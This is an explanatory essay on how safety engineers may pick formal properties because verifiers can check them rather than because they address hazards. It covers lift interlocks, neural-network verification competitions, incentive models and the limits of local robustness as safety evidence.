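# Choosing safety properties because they can be checked rather than because they matter

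## What a safety case, a hazard and a formal property are

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where looking is easy instead of where the missing thing is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a man who drops his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with justified confidence in systems whose failure can do harm. Engineers in this field show the streetlight effect when they prove a precise statement about a system because a program can check it, then present the proof as evidence about a danger the statement doesn't address.

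The joke is about a century old, and the early versions don't mention keys. In *Joke*, a 2013 message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole gave the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924 as the earliest printing he knew. In that version, the man has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and is searching Copley Square.

Proofs of this kind appear as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives a similar definition and ties the argument to a given application in a given environment, so the same machine in a different place needs a new argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed, including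 carmaking and healthcare, and more recently AI developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI versions for mostly justifying a finished model at the point of release, whereas safety engineers begin with a system's hazards and collect evidence about them from design to decommissioning. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms a decision already taken.

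### From harm to proof

Safety analysis should start with harm and work through several steps to proof. In the second chapter of the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, John Thomas calls the harm a loss, meaning anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. A hazard is an earlier state or behaviour of the whole system that, in its surroundings, can lead to a loss. In his example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, because the plant's engineers can control it. They cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, which partly determine whether the release kills anyone. Thomas also warns against listing "brake failure" or "hydraulic leak" as hazards. These are causes, and a list of broken parts will miss accidents in which no part breaks, such as a crew flying a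 working aircraft into a hillside.

In a passenger lift, the loss is that the car crushes someone against the door frame or that someone falls down the shaft. The hazard is that the car moves away from a floor while somebody can still be in the doorway.

A safety requirement is what the system must do, or must not do, to keep a hazard from causing harm. Thomas derives it by negating the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a rule that aircraft must keep minimum separation. For the lift, the car must not leave a floor while somebody can be in the doorway. The European Union's lift directive, *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), requires an interlocking device that prevents the car from starting in normal operation unless all landing doors are shut and locked. It also requires the car to halt if its own doors open.

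The hazard involved a person in a doorway, but the rule is about the doors. This is a good substitution, because a person can hardly stand in a doorway whose doors are shut and locked, and a door contact is much easier to build than a reliable detector of people.

A formal property is a precise statement about a system that is either true or false. "The lift is safe" is too vague to qualify. Let *d* be 1 when the door contacts report every door shut and locked, and 0 otherwise. Let *m* be 1 when the controller orders the motor to run, and 0 otherwise. The property is that in every state the lift can reach, if *m* = 1 then *d* = 1. This doesn't exactly match the directive, which lets a car move with its doors open while it levels itself with the floor, inside a specified zone and at a controlled speed. That movement is legal but violates the property. An engineer could add the zone and the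 speed limit to the formula, but it would then be longer and rely on two more signals.

A single property is seldom enough, either. A lift whose controller never starts the motor satisfies this one. A specification is the set of properties, with their assumptions, against which engineers verify a system. The lift's specification would need at least a second property: if a call is waiting and the doors stay shut, the motor eventually starts.

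A proof is about mathematical objects, so proving something about a physical system requires a mathematical model of the system and another of its surroundings. Suppose a controller runs in a loop. On each pass it reads the door signal *d* and a call signal *r* (1 if a passenger has pressed a button), and it sets *m* to 1 exactly when *r* and *d* are both 1. Between passes, passengers may press buttons and doors may open or close, while *m* keeps its old value. The only assumption about the surroundings is that a mechanical lock holds the doors as long as *m* is 1, so *d* cannot change during that time.

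The proof is by induction. At the start *m* is 0, and the property holds because it restricts only states where *m* is 1. Now suppose it holds at some moment. If the controller acts next, it sets *m* to 1 only when *d* is 1, so the property still holds. If the surroundings act next and *m* is 0, the property holds trivially. If they act and *m* is 1, then *d* is 1 by assumption and the lock keeps it at 1. Every step therefore preserves the property, so it holds after any number of steps, whatever order passengers press the buttons in.

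The last case fails without the assumption about the lock. If a passenger calls, the controller starts the motor, and somebody then forces a door open, *m* is 1 while *d* is 0 until the next pass.

### What a verifier takes in and gives back

For a real controller, a program called a verifier does this work instead of a person. It tries to prove a property for every input in a stated set, or to find an input that breaks it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which the verifier takes a model of the system, *S*, a model of the environment, *E*, and a property, Φ, and reports whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E*. If the answer is no, it typically supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation, such as the forced door. If the answer is yes, some tools supply a certificate.

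In practice, a verifier may also run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer. The invented controller has three on-off signals and so at most 2³ = 8 states, which a program can inspect one at a time. Each additional signal doubles that maximum. Thirty signals allow about a billion states, and three hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers avoid inspecting every state individually by reasoning about whole sets of states at once, using engines such as satisfiability solvers (programs that look for values that make a logical formula true). Engineers routinely use such tools in designing integrated circuits, but the tools aren't guaranteed to finish on other problems. Seshia and colleagues therefore count an efficient decision procedure among the minimum conditions for formal verification.

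The model of the surroundings can be crude, provided that it allows every behaviour that can really occur. The lift example allows passengers to press buttons in patterns no passenger would ever produce, and a property that holds for all the allowed patterns also holds for the real ones. The drawback is false alarms, since a counterexample may rest on behaviour that never occurs. With a lift, engineers can sort these out by hand. With a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues argue, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and such a permissive model would produce too many false alarms to be useful. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) makes the same point more generally: the correctness of ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas robots and other AI systems act in environments that their designers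 know only in part.

Testing, unlike proof, involves running the system on particular inputs and observing what happens. Suppose engineers send a lift on 10,000 trips and it never moves with its doors open. If those trips are a fair and independent sample of later use, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 trips, because at that rate 10,000 clean trips in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. They cannot say that the rate is zero. A proof can rule out the failure entirely, even under combinations of events that no test crew would think to try, but it does so for a model of the lift. The test includes the actual lift's brake, wiring and worn door contacts.

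### Where the lift's property and its hazard separate

On 3 June 2006, a 16-year-old student was backing out of a lift on the 12th floor of a Tokyo apartment building, astride his bicycle, when the car started to rise with both its inner and outer doors open. He died of his injuries. The Japan Times (2006) reported that after the lift had been off and rescuers had freed him, the car rose again and stopped only at its upper limit, just above the top floor. The cause was an abnormality in the braking system, according to The Japan Times (2015). An accident like this can happen without any order to the motor, because a counterweight can pull a lightly loaded car upwards whenever the brake fails to hold it. The property "If *m* = 1 then *d* = 1" can therefore hold throughout. The European directive covers this danger in a separate clause, which requires devices against uncontrolled movement when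 a component fails.

The second accident happened in New York, where a lift moved with its doors open. *Safety Device Was Disabled on New York City Elevator* (Claims Journal, 2012) reports that investigators considered faulty wiring, a power surge and a brake failure, and concluded that the car could have moved only if somebody had bypassed the safety circuit. A mechanic eventually told them under oath that he had temporarily wired round it that morning, which repair crews often do so that they can climb onto the top of the car. With the contacts bypassed, the controller in the illustration would read *d* = 1 while the doors stood open. Its proof would still be valid, but the proof assumes that *d* reflects the position of the doors, and the bypass would make that assumption false.

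### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers have to write such things down in a safety case. One common way of organising a safety case uses three elements. *TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a set of notes on the assurance of self-driving vehicles, defines a claim as an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is the factual material that the justification is based on, such as test records, inspection reports or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The top claim ("the lift is acceptably safe for passengers in this building") is usually too vague for any evidence to support or refute directly, so the engineers divide it into sub-claims, and keep dividing those until they have evidence that bears directly on each of the lowest ones.

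For the lift, one sub-claim would be that the car never leaves a floor while somebody can be in the doorway, and the proof about *m* and *d* would be used to support it. The sub-claim follows from the proof only if the door contacts give correct readings, the brake holds, the program in the lift is the one that the engineers modelled, and mechanics remove their bypass wires. Each of these conditions is a linking premise, a statement that must also be true for a proved property to show that a hazard is under control. Bloomfield and colleagues call such statements side claims. They often leave them out of their own outline for brevity, but add that a real case would have to set them out in detail.

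Their catalogue of standard argument steps, which draws on an analysis of actual safety cases, includes substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. The step depends almost entirely on whether the objects are equivalent. The equivalence between a person in a doorway and an unlocked door is close. The premises that complete it are few and familiar, and an inspector with a torch and a screwdriver can check most of them. The property in the proof is nearly what the engineers wanted to know.

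Machine learning makes it harder to find a formal property that is close to the hazard. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and they think it may be unnecessary to write one. They would rather state a property of the whole vehicle, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. That property is close to the hazard and easy to write, but proving it requires a model of the traffic, which they expect to be very difficult. Other properties concern the network alone, mostly in the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set", and a verifier is more likely to finish checking these. Such a property is a substitute property when, in a safety case, it replaces a requirement that nobody could check.

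*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that developers who have too many automated checks available during design may fix only the faults those checks can catch. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind safety claims in AI governance, calls a claim "fragile" when, among other things, the structure of the evidence does not support the step from evidence to claim. A claim can be fragile in this sense even if the proof beneath it is flawless. In the lift example, engineers started from a crushed passenger and worked towards a formula. The risk is that they start from the formula instead, and choose the property because the last step of the chain is easy.

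## How tools and incentives decide which properties are stated

Verifiers for neural networks accept properties of one general form, and engineers who want a proof have to fit their question into it. A neural network is a function *f*. It takes a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and returns another list, *f*(*x*), such as a score for each object the picture might show. The engineers choose a set *X* of inputs and a condition ψ on the output. The property is then

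∀*x* ∈ *X*: ψ(*f*(*x*)),

which reads "for every input in *X*, the output satisfies ψ". In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, the tool looks for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* whose output breaks ψ, and proves the property by showing that none exists.

Engineers write *X* and ψ in a standard language, VNN-LIB, mostly as linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant. Some questions fit this form well, such as those about ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and outputs a score for each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose the engineers want a network never to advise "no turn" when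 another aircraft is close and straight ahead. *X* limits each input to a range. If *y*₁ is the score for "no turn", ψ is the condition that *y*₁ is greater than at least one of the other four scores.

### How size limits a proof

The simplest way to prove such a property is to push ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a toy example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the second computes *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Suppose the property is *z* ≤ 3. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a tool that tracks only these ranges can only establish that *z* lies between −4 and 4. The property is true, since *z* equals 2*x*₁ and never exceeds 2, but the tool cannot prove it.

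The tool can avoid this problem in two ways. It can keep every quantity as an expression in the original inputs, so that *x*₂ cancels, or it can cut the range of *x*₂ in half and treat each half separately. In either half, the crude method finds that *z* lies between −3 and 3, which is enough. The strongest tools compute careful linear bounds first, then split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, repeatedly if necessary.

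The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Most of the networks that people verify contain units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. If a tool fixes which of the two each unit does, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and each one doubles the number of combinations, as each signal did in the lift. The verification problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

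Memory is the other limit, because the usual tools need a network's weights, and several tables of similar size, to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin built a network with one hidden layer whose weights took up about 4 gigabytes. Verifying it took nearly 27 gigabytes at the peak, and splitting the work across two processors halved the memory load on each. Commercial language models are far larger than that network, which had about a billion weights.

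### What the form leaves out

The formula contains one network, applied once. A team that has updated a braking network may want to check that the new version brakes whenever the old one did, but that property involves two networks. The property that a heavier patient never receives a smaller dose involves only one network, but applied to two patients. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the first version of VNN-LIB could not properly express such properties. A second version, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear operations.

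A harder restriction is that somebody has to define *X* in numbers. No list of inequalities over pixel values picks out the pictures that contain a pedestrian. Engineers can instead take one photograph of a pedestrian and let *X* be every picture that differs from it only slightly at each pixel. The requirement that the classifier give the same answer for every picture in *X* is called local robustness, and it is the most widely studied property of neural networks.

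Researchers have found a partial way round this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest for verifiers that includes a set of problems called cGAN. In these problems, one network is trained to draw the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the drawing, and the property is that its estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network. *X* is now a range of distances, which is much closer to what an engineer cares about than a range of pixel values. But the argument now needs a new linking premise, that the drawings cover the scenes a real camera will capture.

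The form also covers only one step in time. A network that steers a car runs many times a second, each output changes the next input, and the hazard arises over many steps. This restriction also has a workaround, which resembles the induction in the lift example. In cersyve, another set in the 2025 contest, the proposers build the physics of the controlled machine into the network that the verifier receives. A further network, the safety certificate, marks some of the machine's states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state respects the safety limit and that one step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays within the limit indefinitely. The cersyve problems describe a machine with two to six numbers, and a car in traffic needs many more. Some verifiers can also follow a network-controlled car over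 time to see whether it keeps its distance, but the contest doesn't test this.

### What the 2025 competition asked verifiers to prove

The contest is good evidence about which properties people state, because anyone may propose a benchmark and the organisers publish the proposers' explanations. A benchmark is a set of problems consisting of networks, specifications and time limits. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 scored benchmarks, which the table sorts by the kind of property they contain.

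| Kind of property | Main track | Second track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output survives small changes to a given input | CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, CORA, MetaRoom, Dist Shift, safeNLP | ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, Yolo | 10 |
| A rule from the field in which the network works | ACAS Xu, cersyve, NN4Sys, Collins RUL CNN, LinearizeNN, cGAN | ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU | 8 |
| A test of the verifiers themselves | SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU, TLL Verify Bench | Relusplitter | 4 |
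| No description from the proposers | MalBeWare | CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace | 3 |

A few of these benchmarks could go in two rows. Collins RUL CNN, whose networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last, includes robustness as well as rules about the expected output. Relusplitter takes problems from older benchmarks and rewrites the networks to make the same properties harder to prove.

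Robustness to small changes is the largest group, but eight of the 22 benchmarks with a description use rules from the field. One of the eight comes from Collins Aerospace, an aerospace manufacturer that wanted to give the tool builders a realistic aviation problem.

The number of inputs explains much of the division between field rules and robustness. The eight benchmarks with field rules each give the verifier at most about 800 numbers to vary, and five of them give it six or fewer. Such inputs often have a physical meaning, such as a speed or an angle, so an expert can say what the output should be when they fall in a certain range. In seven of the ten robustness benchmarks, the network reads an image of more than 2,500 numbers, and nobody can say what the output should be when pixel 1,407 lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The one thing an engineer can always say is that the answer shouldn't change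 when the pixels barely do. The form of the specification therefore favours robustness in image recognition, even when the engineers have no particular interest in it.

The rules from the field also vary in how close they come to a hazard. An ACAS Xu property restricts the advice a network gives in certain situations, but whether the aircraft collide also depends on the pilots, the sensors and the other aircraft's movements. The rules in NN4Sys concern databases and video streaming, where a wrong output is mostly a nuisance. The physical limits of a power grid in ml4acopf and the stability of a drone in LSNC-ReLU are much closer to something that could hurt people. Both benchmarks were in the second track.

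### Changing the problem to suit the tool

Several proposers describe how they altered their problems so that verifiers could handle them.

NN4Sys includes networks that help a database find records. The original design is a tree, in which a first network chooses which of several others should answer. Verifiers did not support this step well, so NN4Sys replaces the tree with one larger network trained to do the whole job. The specification is written for the larger network, so a proof of it doesn't cover the original design.

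For ViT, the proposers wanted to include transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers. Transformers are hard to verify, so they used unusually small ones, with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and replaced one of the standard components with another. The resulting classifiers sort images into ten categories and are right about 60 per cent of the time. The proposers then removed the test images for which a standard attack could find a counterexample, and those for which a simple method could already prove the property. They kept 100 images for each network. With the most obvious failures removed, a high success rate on this benchmark would be weak evidence of how often such networks are robust.

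The third case, ml4acopf, concerns a network that predicts how to run an electricity grid. The proposers wanted to check whether the worst violations of the grid's limits stay within an acceptable tolerance. VNN-LIB had no sines or cosines, which the physics requires, so they built the calculation of the violations into the network itself, without changing what the property means. But they also adjusted the size of the changes in electricity demand, and the violation they would tolerate, according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. They acknowledge that the changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws. A grid operator would instead choose the tolerance based on how much overload a line can carry before it is damaged or trips.

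Other benchmarks include smaller adjustments. The Yolo benchmark replaces the main part of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network. LSNC-ReLU replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the verifier has to handle only ReLUs. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The MetaRoom paper calls these movements tiny but doesn't explain how the size was chosen.

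Entrants also help decide which problems count most. A benchmark goes into the main track if at least half the teams vote for it, and into the second track if it gets at least one vote. In 2025, 16 benchmarks made the main track and nine did not. ViT and ml4acopf were among the nine, even after the changes. Kaulen and colleagues don't report why teams voted as they did, but the scoring gives a team a reason to prefer problems its tool can solve. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportion of that, so a team whose tool can't read a benchmark's networks gets nothing while a rival can get up to 100.

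These practices are appropriate in a contest meant to compare tools, because a problem that no tool can load, or that every tool solves at once, doesn't separate good tools from bad ones. The organisers also pay for the computers and limit each benchmark to six hours. For ACAS Xu, where some of the original problems took days, they set a limit of 116 seconds per property. On the VNN-COMP website, they ask proposers for benchmarks on "important real-world problems", but they don't present the list as a survey of the most important dangers. An assurance team misuses the list if it picks its properties from there because the tools, file formats and worked examples already exist.

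### What changed in 2026

The following year's contest weakens the case against the tools in some respects. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track grew to 24 benchmarks, including ViT and ml4acopf. The strongest tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track. Tools have also become easier to build. An AI coding assistant built most of Vibecheck, which finished second, in two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University.

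The properties changed less. Every main-track benchmark came in both versions of VNN-LIB, so the older, more limited language could still express all of them. Four new benchmarks existed only in the second version. Judging by their names, they seem to include a car's adaptive cruise control and comparisons between ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues had no descriptions of them to publish. All four went into the second track, where only six of the 13 tools have a score, so by July most teams had yet to show that they could use the more expressive language.

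The only new benchmark in the main track tested local robustness. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, used image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. He gave the winning tool 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 proofs, and it ran out of time on 2,994. In one pair of networks, the wider one was slightly more accurate (85 against 84 per cent), but 14.3 per cent of its proofs ran out of time, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower one. A team that wants few timeouts therefore has a reason to choose a smaller network as well as a simpler property.

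### Paying for the part that can be counted

Tools determine which properties are easy to prove, but whether a team settles for those properties also depends on what the organisation rewards. An assurance engineer's job includes finding out what could go wrong and producing evidence about it. A manager can count proofs, but it is much harder to tell whether a hazard analysis was any good. An accident can show that it was poor, but most poor analyses never lead to one.

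*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this situation with an employer and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The worker chooses a list of efforts *t* at a personal cost *C*(*t*), and the employer receives a benefit *B*(*t*). The employer sees only signals of these efforts that contain some error, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of signal. The worker chooses the efforts that give the highest pay after subtracting the personal cost, so the employer has to set α with this response in mind. In the version the paper studies most closely, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others.

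An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect of incentives can be. An engineer spends *p* hours a week on proofs and *h* hours on hazard analysis. A proof is useful only if it concerns the right property, so suppose the weekly value to the employer is £10 × *p* × *h*. The engineer is content to work 30 hours without a bonus, and working more or less than that has a personal cost of (*p* + *h* − 30)² pounds. On a fixed salary, the engineer has no reason to favour either task and follows the employer's request to split the time equally. The weekly value is then £10 × 15 × 15 = £2,250.

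The employer now adds a bonus of £20 for every hour of proof work, which is easy to verify from the output. Hazard analysis earns no bonus, so the engineer spends all their time on proofs. The engineer also works longer, until the cost of one more hour equals the bonus. That happens when 2(*p* − 30) = 20, at 40 hours. The team now produces more than twice as many proofs, but they have no value because *h* is 0. A bonus of £1 would also have reduced their value to zero, because when two tasks are equally tiring, even a small difference in pay decides which one the engineer does.

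This example is extreme because *p* is multiplied by *h*. If a proof had some worth without any analysis behind it, the loss would be smaller, and a modest bonus might be worthwhile. In general, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the competing tasks become harder to measure. A fixed wage can then be the best contract, even where good measures of one task exist and workers respond strongly to pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom connect this to the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils to improve her own rating.

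They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the others to somebody else. With the same invented numbers, two engineers on fixed salaries who each split their time would together do 30 hours of each task, worth £9,000. If one does only proofs, with the bonus, for 40 hours, and the other does only hazard analysis, on a salary, for 30 hours, their work is worth £12,000. The extra £3,000 easily covers the £100 that the longer week costs the first engineer.

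The two jobs are harder to separate in assurance than in the example, because whoever writes the formal property decides which parts of the hazard to leave out, and that decision belongs to both jobs. If the analyst hands over a requirement that no tool can check, a specialist on a bonus will be tempted to prove something similar instead. The employer would need somebody to compare the requirement with what was proved, and would have to pay that person in a way that doesn't depend on the number of proofs.

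The model also fits because the bonus alone shifts the worker's effort, without any laziness or dishonesty. But it doesn't show how often assurance teams work under such bonuses, and a salaried engineer may never be offered one. The nearest equivalents are probably less direct, such as a release date that depends on a finished safety case, or a conference that accepts a paper because its tool solved more benchmarks. Professional pride and legal liability, which the example left out, work against these incentives.

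### The streetlight in the laboratory

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why many separate groups might all work on the same few properties, which incentives inside one organisation don't explain. The paper studies people who choose among projects of unknown value, where whatever one person finds out becomes public. It argues that knowledge about one fairly good project can leave the whole group worse off.

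In an illustration with invented payoffs, five people choose among five projects. Each project independently has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 20 per cent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 10. In each of two rounds, everyone picks a project and receives its full value, even if others pick it too. After the first round, everyone sees what the chosen projects were worth.

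With no information at the start, the five people spread out and try every project. Each earns 3 on average in the first round. The chance that at least one of the five projects is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. In the second round everybody can move to the best project found and earn about 8 on average, so each person expects to earn roughly 11 in total.

Now suppose everyone learns beforehand that one project is worth exactly 5. Choosing it twice earns a certain 10. Someone who first tries an unknown project expects 3 in the first round and 6 in the second, when they can return to the known project or, with a 20 per cent chance, use a project worth 10. The total is 9, so each person is better off staying with the known project. All five do so, nobody discovers a project worth 10, and each earns 10 instead of about 11. A single explorer would have given up an expected 1 and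 raised the expected earnings of each of the other four by 1, but nobody explores because the explorer bears the loss and the others get most of the benefit.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in a preregistered online experiment with groups of human players in December 2024. Players took turns choosing among five unknown options drawn from a known distribution, and after the first round they saw all the payoffs before choosing again. In other versions, the researchers revealed the value of one option at the start. When that option was of medium value, the groups earned 5 per cent less than groups with no information, and their chance of finding the best outcome fell by 56 per cent. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. The effect shrank but did not disappear when players who chose the same option faced moderate competition for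 its payoff.

Earnings fell so little that someone judging such a group from outside might not notice, even though the chance of a breakthrough fell by more than half.

The same pattern appeared in their data on medical research, which covered 3,864 diseases from 1980 to 2019. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than for diseases where the early candidates had all looked poor. A moderate early find delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. To test whether the early finds caused these differences, the researchers used the fact that genes shared by humans and mice are cheaper to study, and so tend to be explored first for reasons unrelated to their importance. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

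In verification, local robustness is plausibly the known project of medium value, because it has mature tools, standard data and fairly predictable results. Defining "a pedestrian" precisely enough for a verifier would take a team years, and every other team could then use the definition without having done that work. This looks like the same free-rider problem, although nobody has measured it among verification researchers.

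In the game, the known project is worth what the players are told, and its value counts towards the same total as everything else. But a substitute property may be worth much less for safety than its proof suggests, so the game probably understates the problem. Hoelzemann and colleagues expect stronger effects when the information is biased or imprecise. The players also lose their own money when they fail to explore, whereas most of the loss from proving the wrong property falls on passengers or patients, so an assurance team has even less reason to explore. On the other hand, an assurance team works on one known system and can study its accidents and near misses, so its search is better informed than a choice among unlabelled options.

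### When the measure replaces the goal

In both models, people know the real goal but neglect it because they benefit from doing so. Accounting researchers describe a different failure, surrogation, in which managers lose sight of the goal behind a measure and start treating the measure as the goal. For example, a firm that wants loyal customers may track a satisfaction survey, and after a while its managers discuss only the survey.

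In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler ran an experiment on how pay affects whether people acting as managers treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself. Basing their pay on a single measure encouraged this, while using several measures of the same strategy reduced it.

Surrogation matters for assurance because an engineer who has come to think of robustness as safety won't report any doubt, while one who proves robustness only for a bonus can still admit, if asked, that the hazard lies elsewhere. The word "verified" may encourage this confusion, since a "verified" network sounds safe whatever property was proved. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because its participants made business decisions without a hazard list or an independent assessor to satisfy. Its remedy does suggest that a team could try supporting each safety requirement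 with several properties that fail in different ways. The contest shows how difficult that is when the inputs are pixels, since most of its properties are versions of the same one.

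## Local robustness as evidence of safety

The requirement of local robustness, that a classifier's answer survive every small change to one given input, can be written as a formula. Let class(*f*(*x*)) be the class to which the network *f* gives the best score on input *x*. The network is locally robust at *x*, with radius ε, if

∀*x*′: ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(*f*(*x*′)) = class(*f*(*x*)).

The double bars mean the distance between two inputs, which researchers usually measure as the largest change in any single number. If each value in a picture runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, *x*′ can be any picture in which no value has changed by more than one of the 255 steps an ordinary image file can record.

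Researchers became interested in local robustness when they found that they could make accurate networks give wrong answers by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. A proof of local robustness for one picture rules out every such alteration of it, including those no attacker has thought of.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested local robustness on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They picked five inputs arbitrarily and tried five radii at each, from 0.01 to 0.1. At one input, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the network's advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 would. At another, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest radius and about four hours for the largest. They expected that engineers would have to set an acceptable radius for each input, but gave no rule for choosing it.

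### A network that ignores its input

A toy network with one input shows what a proved radius measures. It has two hidden units, both of them ReLUs that compute relu(*x*). The score for "pedestrian" is 0.3 plus the first unit, and the score for "clear road" is the second unit. The network answers "pedestrian" whenever the margin between the scores is positive:

*m*(*x*) = 0.3 + relu(*x*) − relu(*x*).

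The two units are always equal, so the margin is always 0.3.

Suppose a tool that tracks only ranges tries to prove robustness at *x* = 1. For a radius ε below 1, each unit lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The tool combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second, so its lower bound on the margin is

0.3 + (1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 0.3 − 2ε.

The bound is positive only if ε is below 0.15. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and the proof succeeds. At ε = 0.2 the bound is −0.1 and the result is inconclusive, although the real margin hasn't changed.

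A better tool, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines, can prove robustness up to a radius of about 1.34. A tool that also treats positive and negative *x* as separate cases can prove it for any radius. All three results are correct and describe the same network. A team that reports a larger proved radius than last year may have a more robust network or an updated verifier.

The toy network is perfectly robust because it ignores its input. It would answer "pedestrian" on an empty motorway, so a car that relied on it would never move. If the engineers swapped the two labels, the same proof would hold, but the car would never brake for anyone. The formula compares the network's answers only with each other, not with the correct labels. A proved radius therefore means little without an accuracy figure, which would expose a constant network.

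### From test photographs to a car that stops

Suppose that a team building a self-driving car proves local robustness at radius 1/255 around each of 10,000 photographs. Its safety case cites the proofs in support of the claim that the car does not hit people. The argument then needs at least four linking premises:

- The network's answer on each original photograph is right.
- The pictures that the camera takes on the road fall inside the proved regions.
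- The changes that weather, movement and attackers make to a picture are of the kind that the proofs allow.
- The rest of the vehicle turns a right answer into a safe movement.

The first premise, that the network classifies the original photographs correctly, is easy to check, because people can look at 10,000 of them and compare the network's answers with their own. It still matters, because if the network classifies a photograph of a child on a scooter as "clear road", a proof of robustness around that photograph shows that it makes the same mistake on every neighbouring picture.

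The premise about coverage is much harder to defend. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. The region around one photograph is therefore a cube in 3,072 dimensions with sides of at most 2/255, so it fills at most (2/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸, of the space of possible pictures. Ten thousand such regions fill at most about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁴ of the space, and a trillion times as many would fill at most about 10⁻⁶⁴⁵².

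These numbers measure volume rather than risk. Nearly all of the space consists of coloured static that no camera on a road would ever record, and it doesn't matter how the network classifies that. The chance that the next picture from the camera falls inside a proved region matters more, and it may also be low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car is parked, nothing in front of it moves, and electrical noise in the camera leaves each value within one step of the original 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All 3,072 values then stay within one step only 0.999³⁰⁷² of the time, or about 5 per cent, and the chance is lower still once the car moves.

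The team can make a better argument by treating the photographs as a sample. If they fairly represent what the camera will see, and the proof succeeds for every one of them, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the network is robust at all but about 3 in 10,000 future pictures, including pictures that aren't close to any of the originals. This is a sensible reading, although in practice some proofs fail or run out of time. But the claim is statistical, and it depends on the sample just as an ordinary road test does. The team can also use the same photographs to measure directly how often the network is right. The proofs add only that tiny changes to the photographs wouldn't have altered its answers.

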